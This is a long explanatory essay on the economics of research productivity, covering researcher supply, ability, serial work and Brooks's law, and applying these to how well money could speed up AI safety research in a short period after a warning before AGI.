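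Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that as knowledge accumulates, newcomers also have more to learn before they can add to it. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower subject. If they specialize, they need colleagues who know the rest.

His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to the historian he quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

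To see whether this is a general trend, Jones used records of 2.9 million US patents granted between 1963 and 1999. The records don't include inventors' ages, so he looked up names and postal codes on a public birthday website, which gave him a unique match for about 56,000 people. They are not a random sample of inventors, as he acknowledges. He found that:

- the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, and the trend was upward in all 36 technical categories
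- the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35
- inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next

Jones also compared fields, using the number of earlier patents behind each new patent to measure how much knowledge it built on. In fields where patents built on more knowledge, inventors worked in larger teams and specialized more, but they were not noticeably older at their first invention. Jones argues that people avoid careers that require extra years of study unless those careers pay better, so inventors in these fields specialize more narrowly instead of starting later.

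In his model, this burden slows growth much as running out of easy ideas would. But the measured trends look too small to explain most of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. If each patent took as long as before but needed 35% more inventors, patents per inventor would fall by about 1.2% a year, while research productivity in the US economy fell by about 5% a year. Starting 0.66 years later each decade shortens a career of several decades only slightly.

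Some of the decline may have nothing to do with existing knowledge. *against the burden of knowledge*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that extra spending on research may fail to speed up progress because good ideas have more trouble becoming products or because scientific institutions waste the money. Ekerdt and Wu attribute a substantial part of the decline to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded.

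### How well economists know φ

The estimate that φ is between −2 and −3 for the US economy depends on the assumption that twice as many researchers produce twice as much from a given stock of knowledge. Without this assumption, the data hardly constrain φ.

The trouble is that research effort and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data then contain about as much information for separating the two exponents as three uncorrelated observations. The data do give a fair estimate of the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is about 0.25 if more researchers help at all. But very different pairs of exponents give that ratio:

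| Response to more researchers (λ) | Response to existing ideas (φ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 |

If output were proportional to the number of researchers, a 30-fold increase in researchers should have produced many more new ideas than it did, so existing ideas must have made new ones much harder to find. But if extra researchers add almost nothing, the increase should have had little effect on output, and existing ideas must have made new ones easier to find, or growth would have slowed more than it did.

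So a person's view of money should affect their view of existing research. Anyone who thinks extra effort adds little has less reason to read the US record as evidence that existing research makes new research harder. Cook and Corlouer's values for ordinary times, an η of 0.3 and an α of 0, are close to one of the pairs in the table, but probably by chance, since both were quick guesses about a different field.

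Erdil and colleagues also estimated both exponents together. Their results for φ, with some software fields added, look like this:

| Field | Measure of progress | φ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | total factor productivity | −4.4 | standard error 2.5 |
| Stockfish | computation saved | 0.52 | standard error 0.07 |
| Computer vision | computation saved | 0.02 | −3.1 to 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error) | training experience saved | −0.02 | −2.9 to 0.79 |
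| Logic-problem solvers | computation saved | 0.35 | −1.9 to 0.86 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | computation saved | −0.29 | −4.0 to 0.75 |

The ranges for the last four fields are 90% intervals. Each comes from a single figure for how fast the software improved, combined with starting assumptions that put the median φ at 0. The results for computer vision and reinforcement learning are almost exactly 0, so they mostly reflect that assumption. For the US economy, the data don't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect.

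Only the Stockfish estimate is reasonably precise. It rests on 255 measurements of the program's efficiency and daily records of how many tests the developers ran. Stockfish is also closer to a single research field than a national economy is. But developers may run more tests when the work is going well, which would distort the estimate. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but didn't find one.

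Earlier studies disagree just as widely. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.02 to 1.44 for what appears to be the same exponent. One study by Porter and Stern produced values from 0.02 to 1.19, depending on how they set up the calculation. All of these estimates are positive, unlike those from US productivity, perhaps partly because Porter and Stern counted patents. A country that is good at research will have many existing patents and many new ones, even if the existing patents don't help new research.

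Deciding which research to include in the calculation can be hard. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but it depended on work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't tell how much of each to count. The same problem arises in AI safety, because its researchers use tools and methods from the rest of AI research and so build on much more work than safety funders have paid for.

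### From decades to half a year

Even a precise estimate of φ for the US economy would be weak evidence about the late phase, because estimates of φ compare a field with itself many years later, when its people, institutions and problems have changed. The late-phase α compares two versions of the same field on the same day, one of which did more work before the warning. A sudden epidemic is a closer parallel. When COVID-19 emerged, for example, researchers could build only on the coronavirus research that had already been done.

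The burden of knowledge also works differently over six months. Over decades, each new generation has to learn more, which lowers φ. After a warning, existing researchers benefit fully from what they already know without having to learn it again. Newcomers can't catch up in time, however much a funder offers them. So a large body of knowledge may reduce the effect of extra money in the late phase without slowing existing researchers. Cook and Corlouer assume this combination of a low η and a positive α.

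The loss of easy problems applies more directly to the late phase. If safety researchers have already answered the easy questions before a warning, those questions won't be left to work on afterward. But there may be new easy ones, because researchers who can examine a nearly finished AGI may quickly settle questions that they could only speculate about before.

The same system may also show that much of the earlier research was about the wrong kind of AI. Cook and Corlouer's stock excludes research that is no longer useful, so α applies only to what remains. If half of the 26 units in the worked example turned out to be useless, the late phase would produce 1.48 units instead of 1.81. That loss of 0.33 units is small compared with the loss of 13 units of early research.

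The uncertainty about α matters less than one might expect for a funder deciding whether to pay for early research. The next table uses the version of the equation that measures the stock against a reference of 26 units, and shows what happens when a field starts the late phase with 52 units instead.

| Stock exponent (α) | Change in late research, half a year | Change in late research, two years |
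|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as for chips | about +1.3 units | about +5 units |
| 0.3, Cook and Corlouer's value | about +0.4 units | about +1.6 units |
| −2, as for the US economy | about −1.4 units | about −5 units |

In every row, the field also has the 26 extra units themselves. Even if old research got in the way as badly as the pessimistic reading of US productivity suggests, the field would still be far ahead at the end. The sign of α could change the decision if the late phase lasted many years, or if success depended on one result that researchers could reach only by studying the finished system. In the second case, early research would be valuable only for helping them reach that result sooner.

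## Why extra money may add little research

After a warning, it is too late for a funder to add to earlier research, but the funder can still spend more on new research. Cook and Corlouer expect this to achieve very little, mostly for reasons that concern people. Their argument can be set out as follows:

- Useful research needs people who are able and who know the subject.
- The number of such people hardly changes within a few months.
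- Nothing else that money can buy does much of their work for them.
- So extra money raises the pay of people who would have done the research anyway, hires people who are weaker or unprepared, or stays in the bank.

If a town has three doctors, tripling its health budget will get few extra patients treated in the first week of an epidemic. The doctors may earn more, the clinic may hire people with a first-aid certificate, or the money may go unspent until more doctors move to the town.

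The argument could be broadly right without justifying the value of η that Cook and Corlouer chose. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and a funder doubles the budget to hire another 100 at the same pay. If η is 0.3, research rises by 23%, so the newcomers together do the work of 23 of the original researchers. If η is 0.05, as Cook and Corlouer assume for the late phase, research rises by 3.5%, so the newcomers together do the work of fewer than four. Most of the evidence on researchers' pay and ability suggests that extra money adds less and less research, but not that it adds as little as an η of 0.05 implies.

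### Higher pay for the same work

A budget increase goes mostly into pay when few people respond to higher pay. Let w be yearly pay and L the number of researchers, so that the budget x is w · L. Suppose also that L is proportional to w^ε, where ε (the elasticity of supply) measures how strongly the number of researchers responds to pay. Then:

L is proportional to x^(ε/(1+ε))

If every researcher produces the same amount, the spending exponent η is ε/(1+ε). If doubling pay doubles the number of researchers, η is 0.5. If it brings in 35% more researchers, η is 0.3. η would be as low as 0.05 only if doubling pay brought in just 4% or so more researchers.

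Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US survey data to show that federal research spending raises scientists' pay significantly, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of what this spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high, because the supply of scientists responds little to pay. On those figures, a programme that seemed to buy 100 units of research would have bought between 67 and 77.

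That is a large loss, but most of the effect remains. However, federal budgets change over years, which gives students time to train and other people time to move. Fewer people could respond within half a year, so more of the money would go into higher pay.

According to *rerouting the pork barrel*, an article that discusses Goolsbee's results, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers missed out on the pay rises because their work had little to do with defence. If civil engineers could easily have become aeronautical engineers, many would have done so, and the difference in pay would have shrunk. So there was probably a shortage of people who knew about aircraft rather than of able engineers.

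Higher pay also affects research that the funder doesn't support. Goolsbee points out that firms without federal support have to pay their scientists more too, which reduces the research they do. In AI safety, if a donor offers large salaries, a university group with a fixed budget could lose people and be unable to replace them. The donor would see its own projects grow and might not notice that others had shrunk.

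Some US states give tax credits to companies that do research. Wilson, in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, analysed data from 1981 to 2004 and estimated that when the cost of doing research in a state falls by 1%, research there eventually rises by about 2.5%. But Wilson also found that nearly all of the increase came from other states. A funder therefore can't judge its effect on total research by looking only at the research it pays for. The finding doesn't prove that researchers are scarce, because a company can move a laboratory to save tax even when researchers are plentiful.

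After a warning, a funder can help by drawing researchers away from less urgent work, even if the total amount of research in the economy stays the same. But this achieves nothing if the recruits were already doing equally useful safety research for someone else.

Cook and Corlouer suggest that people who believe AGI is near care little about pay. If so, higher salaries would attract few of them, but researchers already at work wouldn't demand higher salaries either. The funder would then spend less, and would still have the unspent money if the warning turned out to be false.

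### How fast new people can arrive

Many people move into and out of research over a year or two. Using a survey that followed 36,889 US graduates from 2013 to 2015, Ekerdt and Wu found that about 21% of those doing research in 2015 had been doing other work in 2013, and 24% of those doing research in 2013 had left by 2015. At that pace, newcomers would make up about 5% of researchers after half a year.

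Some of this movement may be errors in the records. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare the graduate survey with another survey, which shows 27% of scientists and engineers leaving for different occupations within one year. The graduate survey shows only 16% leaving over two or three years. Fewer people should leave in one year than in two or three, so at least one survey probably misclassifies some jobs.

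A funder in a hurry would try to recruit scientists faster than usual. Scientists can change subject quickly, as many did in 2020, but Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) note in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* that researchers face large adjustment costs, citing a 2020 study by Myers. A chemist who moves to a new problem, for example, has to abandon half-finished experiments and learn what others in the new field already know.

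This matters more the shorter the late phase is. A newcomer who needs three months to become useful would contribute for 21 months of a two-year late phase but only three months of a six-month one. If AGI arrived a month after the warning, she would contribute nothing. Cook and Corlouer consider all three lengths possible.

Able people may be less scarce than the small size of the AI safety field suggests. If a researcher costs, say, $200,000 a year, the field's 2022 research budget of about $45 million would pay for at most 225 people, and the $400 million a year in the worked example would pay for 2,000. Ekerdt and Wu's data suggest that about 1.4% of the US labour force, or more than two million people, worked in research in 2017. Hiring 2,000 people would take about one in every thousand of them. The country would not run out of able researchers, but the field could easily have trouble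 finding suitable people and teaching them in time.

### Whether a growing field hires weaker people

If a field has already hired the best people, the next ones it hires will be worse. Ekerdt and Wu built a model of who becomes a researcher to estimate how much this happened in the United States between 1960 and 2017.

In the model, people differ in how much they gain from college and in how good they would be at research and at other graduate jobs. They go to college if they expect it to be worth the cost. Graduates then choose research or another job, whichever offers them the better mix of pay and other benefits. The distribution of ability in the population never changes, so the average ability of researchers can change only if different people choose research.

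Growth in a profession can raise or lower the average ability of its members. If the best potential researchers were also the best-paid bankers, they would be the last to switch to research, and growth would raise the average. Ekerdt and Wu compared people who changed jobs with people who didn't, assuming that those who switched had been the closest to indifferent between the two kinds of work. People who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers who are nearly indifferent are less able than the average researcher. Earnings among researchers and other graduates had also become more unequal since 1960, as we would expect if weaker people had joined stronger ones.

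Ekerdt and Wu then chose the model's numbers so that it reproduced these patterns and the share of people in each kind of work. They estimated that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Over the same period, the share of the labour force in research rose from about 0.6% to 1.4%. These figures imply that research ability per member of the labour force rose by less than a fifth, although the share in research more than doubled. In the 2026 appendix, they put the fall in average ability at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021.

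The loss in researchers' average ability depends on the share of people who do research, not on their number. If the population doubled and the same share went into research, there would be twice as many researchers with the same average ability.

The fall in researchers' ability affects the estimate of φ, the exponent on existing ideas. If US productivity grows by 1.5% a year and researchers are as able as they were in 1960, φ is −0.72, so existing ideas make new ones harder to find. After allowing for the fall in ability, Ekerdt and Wu get a φ of 0.07, so existing ideas make almost no difference.

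In Charles Jones's growth model, income per person eventually grows at the rate of population growth divided by 1 − φ. If the population grows by 1% a year, the change in φ raises long-run income growth from 0.58% to 1.08% a year, a factor of 1.85. The forecast is higher because ability stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising, whereas a negative φ would slow research permanently.

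The figure of 1.85 may be too high. It is based on the number of researchers growing by 2.6% a year, but Ekerdt and Wu also write that the number rose sixfold in 57 years, which is about 3.2% a year. At that rate, the figure would be about 1.6.

Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of ability relies on the strong assumption that differences in ability explain the whole increase in earnings inequality among researchers and other graduates. Earnings can also become more unequal for other reasons, for example because a few technology companies start paying far more than everyone else. The sensitivity analysis in their 2026 appendix implies that if ability explained only nine-tenths of the increase, the estimated fall would be roughly 15% smaller.

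Evidence that doesn't depend on earnings also suggests that ability fell. Ekerdt and Wu cite a study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, which found that the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after Denmark expanded its PhD programmes in 2002. Ekerdt and Wu also compared scores on a military aptitude test from two US surveys of young people, begun in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more varied scores, while other workers' scores showed no such change.

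Ekerdt and Wu also found that, other things equal, inventors who obtained their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. But in any given year the later inventors had less experience, and Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that they can't fully separate experience from ability. The burden of knowledge could also explain some of the difference.

Recruiting abroad could make up for some of the loss. The foreign-born share of the US labour force rose from about 6% in 1970 to 18% in 2021, and foreign-born graduates were more likely to be researchers. When Ekerdt and Wu allowed immigrants to differ from other people in average ability, the estimated fall since 1970 shrank from 37.6% to 31.7%. However, this version implies that immigrants' average research ability was 85% higher in 2021, which they consider implausible. For a funder with half a year,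 the main difficulty would be getting visas and security checks in time.

Most of this evidence is about a different kind of growth, so it gives little support to the claim that money spent after a warning would hire weak people. In the model, almost the whole fall in ability comes from the expansion of college education, which brought less able people into graduate work of every kind. A funder responding to a warning would instead recruit people who had already graduated. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that drawing more existing graduates into research lowers average ability only slightly. Ability in research and ability in other graduate jobs are closely correlated (0.96), so other professions contain many people who could have been good researchers.

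The model also assumes that a graduate who switches to research is fully productive straight away. In a real late phase, newcomers might be as clever as the existing researchers but would know much less about the problem.

### How unequal researchers are

The effect of extra money also depends on who gets it. Bertolotti and colleagues asked professors at about 150 US institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. A professor who would give up a lot of salary for a grant presumably expects to achieve a lot with it, so the answers indicate how productive researchers believe they are. By this measure, a researcher at the 90th percentile of a broad field is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. The ratio is about 29 within narrower fields.

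With a ratio of 29, the best tenth of researchers would produce about half of all research and the weaker half about 9%, if the logarithm of productivity followed a bell curve and everyone had the same funding and time. If a field already employed the better half and doubled in size by hiring the weaker half, its output would rise by about 10%. Doubling the budget would therefore add little research, though still about three times as much as an η of 0.05 implies.

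Real funders aren't this good at choosing. Bertolotti and colleagues calculated how much funding and time each researcher should get to maximize total output. The correlation between these ideal amounts and the actual ones is mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. More productive researchers tend to get more, but some get far less than they could use well.

Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that dividing existing resources better could increase output by about 160%, and that under the current division, the same increase would take only about 40% more funding. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 40% more money would normally buy at most 40% more research. Bertolotti and colleagues describe their results as plausible upper bounds. The estimates also rely on professors' answers to hypothetical questions, and some of the professors probably overrate themselves.

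Extra spending after a warning could achieve a lot if productive people are short of money, but the funder would have to identify them within weeks. Bertolotti and colleagues found that the gap between what researchers have and what they should have is often difficult to predict. They also can't tell how much of a researcher's productivity comes from personal ability and how much from earlier advantages. Someone who looks brilliant may owe a lot to an excellent team, and might achieve much less alone on a new project. A funder would do better to find out who is good before the warning, for example by giving many people small grants.

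Money can also buy more time from people who already know the subject. The median professor in the survey would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding and $68 for one hour less of administration. At those rates, one hour less of administration is worth as much to that professor as $680 of research funding. A funder could pay other people to do an expert's accounts and teach her students. If she now spends half her working time on research, this could double her contribution without anyone new having to learn the subject. But experts who already spend all their working time on research have no other work to hand over, and people inside an AI laboratory probably don't have students to teach.

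### What training can change

Some differences between researchers come from training. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* compares applicants to MIT's economics PhD programme whom the admissions committee ranked similarly. Graduates of eight elite programmes later produced 60 to 75% more publications, weighted by impact, than comparable graduates of other US programmes. Better teaching probably explains part of this, although elite graduates may also benefit from better contacts and jobs.

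Training researchers takes years, and so does finding out which of them are good. UAlbany's *Mapping Innovation, Output in the Publishing Life Cycle* describes a study of scientists' output over their careers by Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023). It reports that the quality of an individual's research declines with experience, but that researchers who are still active have more ability on average than young ones, because weaker researchers tend to leave. A funder who hires many young people at once will hire some who would have left within a few years, and won't have time to find out which ones they are.

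The title of Romer's (2001) chapter, *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, names a funder's two options. Research grants increase the demand for scientists, and scholarships increase the supply. A funder can pay for both before a warning, but a student who starts a PhD on the day of the warning will still be taking courses when a six-month late phase ends.

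### Talent, familiarity and permission

A field that is said to be short of talent may have too few able people. It may also be that plenty of able people haven't learned the subject, or have learned it but aren't allowed to see the system they would need to study.

Suppose a family owns a medieval queen's letters and lets only two historians read them. Permission is scarce because of the family's rule, which excludes even an excellent historian who reads the queen's handwriting easily. Talent is also scarce if few people could ever become excellent historians, and familiarity is scarce if few historians can read the handwriting and the others would need months of practice.

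The remedies are different. The table includes access agreements, in which an AI company promises to let certain outsiders study its systems under agreed conditions.

| What is scarce | Money after a warning | Time before a warning | An access agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | can attract able people from other jobs | allows a field to train people and find out who is good | doesn't help |
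| Familiarity with the problem | can free experts from other duties and bring back people who have left | lets people learn by working on the problem | lets outsiders practise on real systems, if it starts early |
| Permission to see the system | can pay for secure rooms and background checks, but not for the permission itself | allows a company and outsiders to build trust | lets more people in |

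To do the work, a person needs ability, good knowledge of the problem and admission by the company. Suppose 1,000 people are able, 200 of them know the problem well, and the company admits 12 of those 200. If a funder trains another 200 people but the company still admits only 12, no more people can do the work. If the company admits 100, more than eight times as many can. If it admits everyone qualified, the number who know the problem well becomes the limit, and money can help by paying some of the other 800 to learn.

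An access agreement can therefore make a funder's savings more useful. Once the company agrees to admit hundreds of people, the funder can use its reserve to pay some people who would otherwise have done something else. The agreement would increase both the level of output, k, and how strongly output responds to money, η.

Even if money works fairly well in ordinary science, it might add almost no research in a late phase where one company controls the only system worth studying, because researchers would need that company's permission. The studies of pay and ability provide little evidence about this problem, because ordinary science rarely depends so much on permission. A newcomer to chemistry, for example, can read the journals and buy the equipment.

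For η to be as low as 0.05, about 85% of useful research would have to be closed to donors. This assumes that money has no effect on research inside the company, and that research open to outsiders has an η of 0.3, as in ordinary times. Doubling the donors' spending would then raise total useful research by only 3.5%. If half of all useful research were open to outsiders, the same doubling would raise the total by about 12%.

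We would therefore get an η of roughly 0.05 if about 85% of useful late-phase research happened where donors couldn't pay for more of it. That is plausible for the finished, withheld AGI that Cook and Corlouer had in mind, but much less plausible for a public accident years earlier.

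## Why some research cannot be sped up by adding people

Even if an AI company admitted every qualified researcher, some of the work would go no faster. If a plant breeder needs six generations of wheat and can grow one a year, the work will take six years. Sowing more fields won't shorten that, because each generation grows from the seed of the one before.

### The longest chain of steps

To find out how serial a project is, we can list its steps, note how long each one takes and what it needs, and look for the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest. The project can't finish sooner than that chain, however many people join. In this invented example, each step occupies one person:

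| Step | Time | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Build an instrument | 3 months | nothing |
| Collect samples | 2 months | nothing |
| Write a program for the analysis | 5 months | nothing |
| Measure the samples | 4 months | the instrument and the samples |
| Analyse the measurements | 2 months | the measurements and the program |

One person would need 16 months to do all the work. The longest chain of dependent tasks, from building the instrument through measuring to the analysis, takes nine months. Two people can finish in that time because one can collect the samples and write the program while the other works through the chain. A third person would not make the work any faster.

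Research that only a few people can do isn't necessarily serial. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, is judgement about which questions matter and how to state them precisely. Few people may have that judgement, but if a hundred more did, they could think about a hundred questions at once.

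One way to tell whether a field lacks people or its work is serial is to imagine a hundred copies of its best researcher, all with full access. If they would finish much sooner than the original, the field was short of people, and if they would finish no sooner, the work is serial. By this test, Cook and Corlouer's example of a few experts with sole access to an AGI mainly illustrates a shortage of people.

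Research can also be hard without being serial. Testing a million chemical compounds against a disease is a huge job, but a thousand laboratories can take a thousand each. Serial work can be easy, as when researchers wait for wheat to grow.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described the same limit for programs that run on many processors. Suppose that a project contains W person-months of work, that D of them must follow one another, and that n people can share the rest equally. If the two parts can't overlap, the project takes:

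time = D + (W − D) / n

With W at 100 and D at 10, one person takes 100 months, ten people take 19, and a hundred take about 11. Overlapping the two parts would save some time, but no number of people could finish in less than 10 months.

Textbooks usually state Amdahl's law in percentages. If 10% of a project is serial, extra people can make it at most ten times as fast. This can mislead a funder who has a deadline, because whether a project can finish in time depends on how long its serial part takes, not on its share of the total work. Suppose one project contains 100 person-months of work and another contains 10,000, and each has a serial part that takes 10 months. Only 0.1% of the larger project is serial, so extra people can make it almost a thousand times as fast. But if AGI arrives six months after the warning, neither project will be finished.

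A field can sometimes trade people for time by guessing. Suppose that a project has ten steps of a month each, and that each step has four possible results. While one team works on the first step, four others can start on the second, each assuming a different result. At the end of the month the field keeps the work of the team that guessed right. Guessing further ahead saves more time, but takes far more teams:

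| Time for all ten steps | Teams needed |
|---|---|
| 10 months | 1 |
| 5 months | 5 |
| 2 months | 341 |
| 1 month | 349,525 |

The last halving, from two months to one, multiplies the number of teams needed by about a thousand. Guessing also requires a list of possible results, which nobody has for a concept that doesn't exist yet.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers the extreme case of testing every possible AI model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, storing every possible version would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe. He also points out that AI experiments consist partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes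 faster chips or some other technical advance.

### Soares's thousand person-years

Nobody knows how long the longest chain in AI safety research is. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that alignment research contains long ones, and that time for serial work is what the field is shortest of. He used an invented example:

- Aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research.
- Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time.
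- The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and extra people can't shorten any of the four.

Forty people could do everything in 25 years. Four of them would take one long piece each, and the other 36 would do five short pieces each. With more time, fewer people would be enough:

| Years until AGI | Researchers needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20 |
| 35 | 29 |
| 26 | 40 |
| 24 | no number is enough |

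If AGI is 26 years away, losing two years therefore leaves too little time to finish the long pieces, although each makes up only 2.5% of the total work. Soares was answering researchers who grant that their work brings AGI closer but think it advances alignment more. In his example, they could complete all 900 person-years of divisible work, which is 90% of the total, and still make it impossible to finish the rest in time by bringing AGI forward two years.

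The numbers only illustrate what would follow if alignment research had such long chains. Soares thinks it does, mostly because of examples from the history of mathematics and physics. He thinks research is more serial the more it depends on having the right concepts. Many people can work at the same time on observing how AI models behave. But he finds it hard to imagine Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without someone rethinking the basic concepts for years.

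Soares also thinks that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation then learns the techniques while still young enough to find a new way of seeing the problem. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many brilliant people join. He expects a handful of years at best between a rudimentary AGI and the deadline.

Soares picked famous cases and didn't compare them with conceptual problems that a group solved quickly. The cases also don't show why the work took so long. Einstein may have needed years because each idea depended on the one before, or because he was waiting for an idea that somebody else might have had sooner. If one person has the same chance of having a decisive idea each year, and would take 20 years on average, then the first of ten such people working independently would have it after two years on average.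 So a discovery that took one person decades could still have come much sooner with more people working on it.

The argument about generations is harder to answer, because nobody can train a new generation of researchers in half a year. People from other fields might lack the old habits of thought too, but they would have to learn the techniques first.

Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2013. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI is "friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe for humanity), he suggested that safe AI depends more on mathematics and insight, while developers could put together unsafe AI from many separate pieces. Economic growth would then speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI. Grace replied in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth also lets each person do more in a working life, for example by providing robotic cars that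 free the hours people now spend driving. One person can then do in sequence work that several people would otherwise have shared, and fewer new people have to learn the subject from scratch.

Grace's reply also applies to a late phase. A step in the chain may take a certain number of hours of an expert's attention, whereas the deadline is a date. If a step takes 1,000 hours, an expert who can spare 20 hours a week needs almost a year, and one who can spare 40 needs about half a year. A funder who pays someone else to do her other work can therefore shorten the chain, but only until she spends all her working time on it. (AI systems that think faster than people could shorten it further.)

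### Whether alignment researchers stack

Soares has also claimed that alignment researchers don't "stack". If they did, four times as many skilled researchers would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his view, strong newcomers mostly start their own lines of work, which doesn't speed up anyone else's.

Even if he is right, more researchers would mean more attempts. If each line of work has an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty succeeds. But if every line needs eight years and AGI is six years away, none of the twenty will finish in time. They may also all fail because they share a mistake. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr, who thought differently from each other, may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

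Parallel attempts can save time as well as raise the chance of success. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) asked when the US Air Force should develop several competing designs at once. He found that the case for doing so is clearest when the advance it wants is large, when it is very unclear which design is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Suppose a field has three ideas, only one of which will work, and each takes two months to test. Testing them in turn could take six months, the whole of Cook and Corlouer's late phase, whereas testing all three at once takes two.

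Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finds that supporting more approaches makes sense when success would be more valuable and when each approach is less likely to succeed. A last-minute search for a way to make AGI safe would meet both conditions. However, the field would need enough people with the access required to run the tests.

The work might also be easier to divide among people after a warning than before it. Soares accepts that many people could study the behaviour of the first artificial mind in parallel if researchers had good enough tools for looking inside it, though he doubts that the field will get that far. But even this work has a serial part, because someone has to invent a reliable method before a thousand people can apply it. If inventing the method takes five months of a six-month late phase, only one month is left for using it, whereas a field that already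 has the method when the warning comes can use it for all six.

Alignment researchers may also fail to stack because there are too few of them. Someone with experience of academia guessed on LessWrong that among competent researchers interested in the same topic, only one pair in 200 to 1,000 would think alike enough, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive on a new problem. At one pair in 500, a field of ten people, with 45 possible pairs, would probably contain no such pair, while a field of a hundred would contain about ten. If that guess is roughly right, newcomers could fail to stack in a small field and begin to stack in a larger one. The pairs would still need time to find each other, so it would help if the field grew before the warning.

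Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, appears to reject the broader claim that safety work is harder to divide among people than other AI research, according to a reply to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*

### How many years serial work needs

Toby Ord (2014), writing for the Global Priorities Project, gave serial depth as one reason to do some research on existential risks early. He compared it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. If avoiding a risk takes a long series of deep discoveries, people who start late have to work in parallel, and each of them adds less. But he was least certain of this reason. The examples he knew from business had a time scale of a couple of years at most, and research done too early may turn out to be about the wrong problem.

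Ord and Soares disagree about whether a funder should pay for serial research decades ahead, but they disagree less about the late phase. A remaining chain of two years would be four times as long as the half-year that Cook and Corlouer expect. A funder confident that AGI is twenty years away can wait before starting such a chain, but one who plans to start at the warning can't.

Business examples may also understate how long research takes, because a company that builds an accounting program knows roughly what it wants to build. Ord mentions *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system. Its best-known claim, Brooks's law, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*. McConnell (1999) reports in *Brooks' Law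 Repealed?* that twenty years later Brooks still considered it the best rough approximation to the truth.

One reason for Brooks's law is that newcomers have to learn about the project before they can contribute. Suppose that ten people are working on a project and ten more join. For two months the newcomers contribute nothing, and training them takes half of the original team's time. If the original ten would have finished in two months, adding the newcomers delays the project by two weeks. If the original ten would have needed six months, the larger team finishes in four and a half. The break-even point is three months. Whether the law holds therefore depends on how much work is left, and a funder should recruit in the first weeks of a late phase or hardly at all.

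The other reason is that people have to spend time communicating. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, explains that the benefit of dividing work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while the effort of coordinating them grows with the square of that number. If everyone has to spend 1% of their time with each colleague, ten people do the work of about nine, fifty do the work of about 25, and a hundred do the work of one. Real teams avoid the last result by splitting into groups that rarely need to talk to each other.

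A project could lose time to training and meetings even if none of its steps depended on another. That delay is separate from the time needed for serial work, which could take years even if no time were lost to training or meetings. Brooks's law therefore supports the claim that extra money adds little in a short late phase, but it isn't evidence of how long the sequences of dependent steps in research are.

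The evidence for Brooks' law is mixed. QSM's *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* uses a software-estimation company's records of past projects. Large teams didn't take notably longer than average, and they helped somewhat on small projects, but the benefit disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. On large projects, a big team affected cost and quality more clearly than schedule. The paper mainly compares large teams with the average, so it is weak evidence about people who join halfway through. Adding people late is common nonetheless. McConnell cites a British study in which about half of the managers of badly overrun projects tried it.

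In *A theorem of software engineering*, Meyer (2019) considers some of the folk wisdom about adding staff wrong. He prefers a result from the early work of the software engineer Barry Boehm, which McConnell calls the "Shortest Possible Schedule". Extra people may speed up a project until it reaches its minimum duration, but they can't shorten it further. This result is closer to the idea of serial research than Brooks's law is.

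### Which exponent describes serial research

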